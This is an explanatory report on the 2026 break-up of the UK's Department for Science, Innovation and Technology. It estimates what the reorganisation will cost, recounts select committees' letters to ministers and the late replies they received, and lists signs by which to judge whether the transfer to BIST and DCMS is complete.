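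The energy department had a transition director in 2023. John Redwood asked for someone to be in charge of the DSIT transfer, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone is. It is also unconfirmed where BIST has its headquarters and whether DSIT's former staff have changed buildings.

### What the change is likely to cost

The government has not published a cost for abolishing DSIT. Dunlop says such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, pay and lost productivity. Her main source is a 2019 study by her colleagues Durrant and Tetlow. According to Huxiu, the Institute for Government puts the initial cost of a new or medium-sized merged department at about £15 million. Lost productivity costs much more, and BEIS took two years to start working normally. These figures come from earlier reorganisations, so they are at best a rough guide to the cost of this one.

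A rough estimate of the cost of abolishing DSIT is £70 million to £130 million, including lost work. At £15 million each, setting up BIST and the enlarged DCMS would cost £30 million, or £45 million if the changes at the Cabinet Office cost another £15 million. DSIT and its agencies spent £421 million on staff in 2025-26. If those staff lost a tenth of their working time for a year, the lost work would be worth about £42 million, or £84 million if they lost a fifth.

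The estimate depends mostly on the share of staff time lost, which is a guess. If staff lost a fifth of their time for two years, the time BEIS took to recover, the total would be about £210 million, close to Dunlop's range. The estimate leaves out time lost by companies, universities and the staff of the receiving departments, as well as permanent pay rises. Each extra £1,000 on the average salary of DSIT's former staff would cost about £4 million a year. If BIST had to raise the pay of the old business department's staff instead, the same increase would cost about £7.5 million a year.

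Even the highest of these totals is little more than 1% of what DSIT spent in a year, so cost alone is a weak argument against the break-up. But the reorganisation could easily use up a year of the savings that ministers expect. DSIT and the old business department had promised efficiency savings of £107 million a year by 2028-29.

The National Audit Office says BIST will need to track the costs and benefits of the change. That would be easier if BIST had recorded what things cost before July, but there is no public sign that it did. Although BIST will be able to count the new laptops without such a record, it will struggle to work out how much time its staff lost.

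### The committees' questions

Two Commons committees asked for details in the summer. Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee wrote to Reynolds on 22 July, the day after the official announcement. It asked for a full list of BIST's policy areas, teams and ministers, including those shared with other departments, and for the location of its headquarters and any new regional offices.

Most of the letter's difficult questions were about money. The committee asked for BIST's budget in all four of the Treasury's categories, which separate day-to-day spending from investment, and spending within fixed limits from spending that is harder to control, such as some pension costs. It also asked what liabilities BIST had inherited from DSIT, and sought a promise that BIST would keep publishing clear notes with its Estimates. Byrne said Parliament needed this information "at the earliest possible opportunity".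 It is unconfirmed whether Reynolds has replied.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Reynolds, Nandy and Haigh on 3 August (*Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). The press had reported a list showing where each DSIT team would go, but ministers had not confirmed it. Onwurah said this concerned both her committee and "the thousands of civil servants affected" (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). She asked them to reply by 21 August, saying whether the list was accurate, when each team would finish moving, when ministers' responsibilities would be final, and whether there would still be ministers dedicated to digital infrastructure and online safety.

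Computer Weekly described an internal document of this kind and said DSIT had confirmed it. The document listed GDS, cyber security, digital identity, digital inclusion and digital infrastructure as moving to DCMS. Research, the UK Space Agency, the Office for Life Sciences, the Intellectual Property Office, and the government's national technology adviser and chief scientific adviser were to move to BIST. If this was the list Onwurah meant, Computer Weekly had received a clearer answer than the select committee had.

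The document was largely right. All the teams it listed for DCMS appear in that department's September chart, and most of the bodies it listed for BIST are now in Chris McDonald's official brief. Ministers could therefore have confirmed most of the list in August. They may have been waiting to settle the details of a few teams, but this left the staff in all the other teams waiting too.

Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy sent Onwurah's committee a joint letter, apparently their reply, on 8 September, 18 days after the deadline. The committee published it the next day on the page for its own session on the break-up, which is also called *Machinery of Government changes*. That was also the date of Nandy and Reynolds's late reply to the questions the committee had put to DSIT in July.

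The Cabinet Office took longer still to update its list of ministers' responsibilities, *Government ministers and responsibilities*, which it did on 15 October, almost three months after the break-up. By November, Ian Murray's title included online safety, which answers one of Onwurah's questions. Neither his title nor Baroness Lloyd's mentions digital infrastructure.

Onwurah said in July that she expected her committee to look into the closure in the autumn, Trendall reported. The committee held one day of hearings on 15 September rather than a full inquiry. The witnesses were Simon Kaye of Re:State, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, Alicia Greated of CaSE, Paul Nurse of the Royal Society, Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute and Dom Hallas of Startup Coalition. None was a minister or official running the transfer. It is unconfirmed whether the committee plans to question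 the people running it or to publish a report.

### Signs that a transfer is complete or failing

An outsider can check the legal part fairly easily, because a transfer of functions order will appear on the government's legislation website with the date it comes into force and a list of the laws it changes. If there is still no order by the spring of 2027, the government will have taken about twice as long as it did in 2016.

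The Supplementary Estimate in early 2027 should show how much money left DSIT and how much each of the three departments received. The total received should match the amount that left. A gap could mean that a programme lost funding during the move, though it could also reflect a change in accounting. DSIT should then have no Estimate for 2027-28.

Staff changes are harder to track, but management charts help. DCMS's transfer will be much further along when it has one finance team, one chief operating officer and no posts marked "interim" on its chart. It would be a bad sign if DSIT's former staff were still on separate pay scales and computer systems in 2028, or if many of the specialists at GDS and AISI had left. Staff surveys should give some warning. DSIT's engagement score was already below average, so a further fall among its former teams would be worrying.

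The quality of the answers Parliament gets is also useful evidence. Late replies in the first summer are forgivable because ministers were new and many officials did not know where they would be working. If committees are still getting late replies in 2027, or two departments each tell MPs that the other is responsible, the problem is probably how the work was divided.
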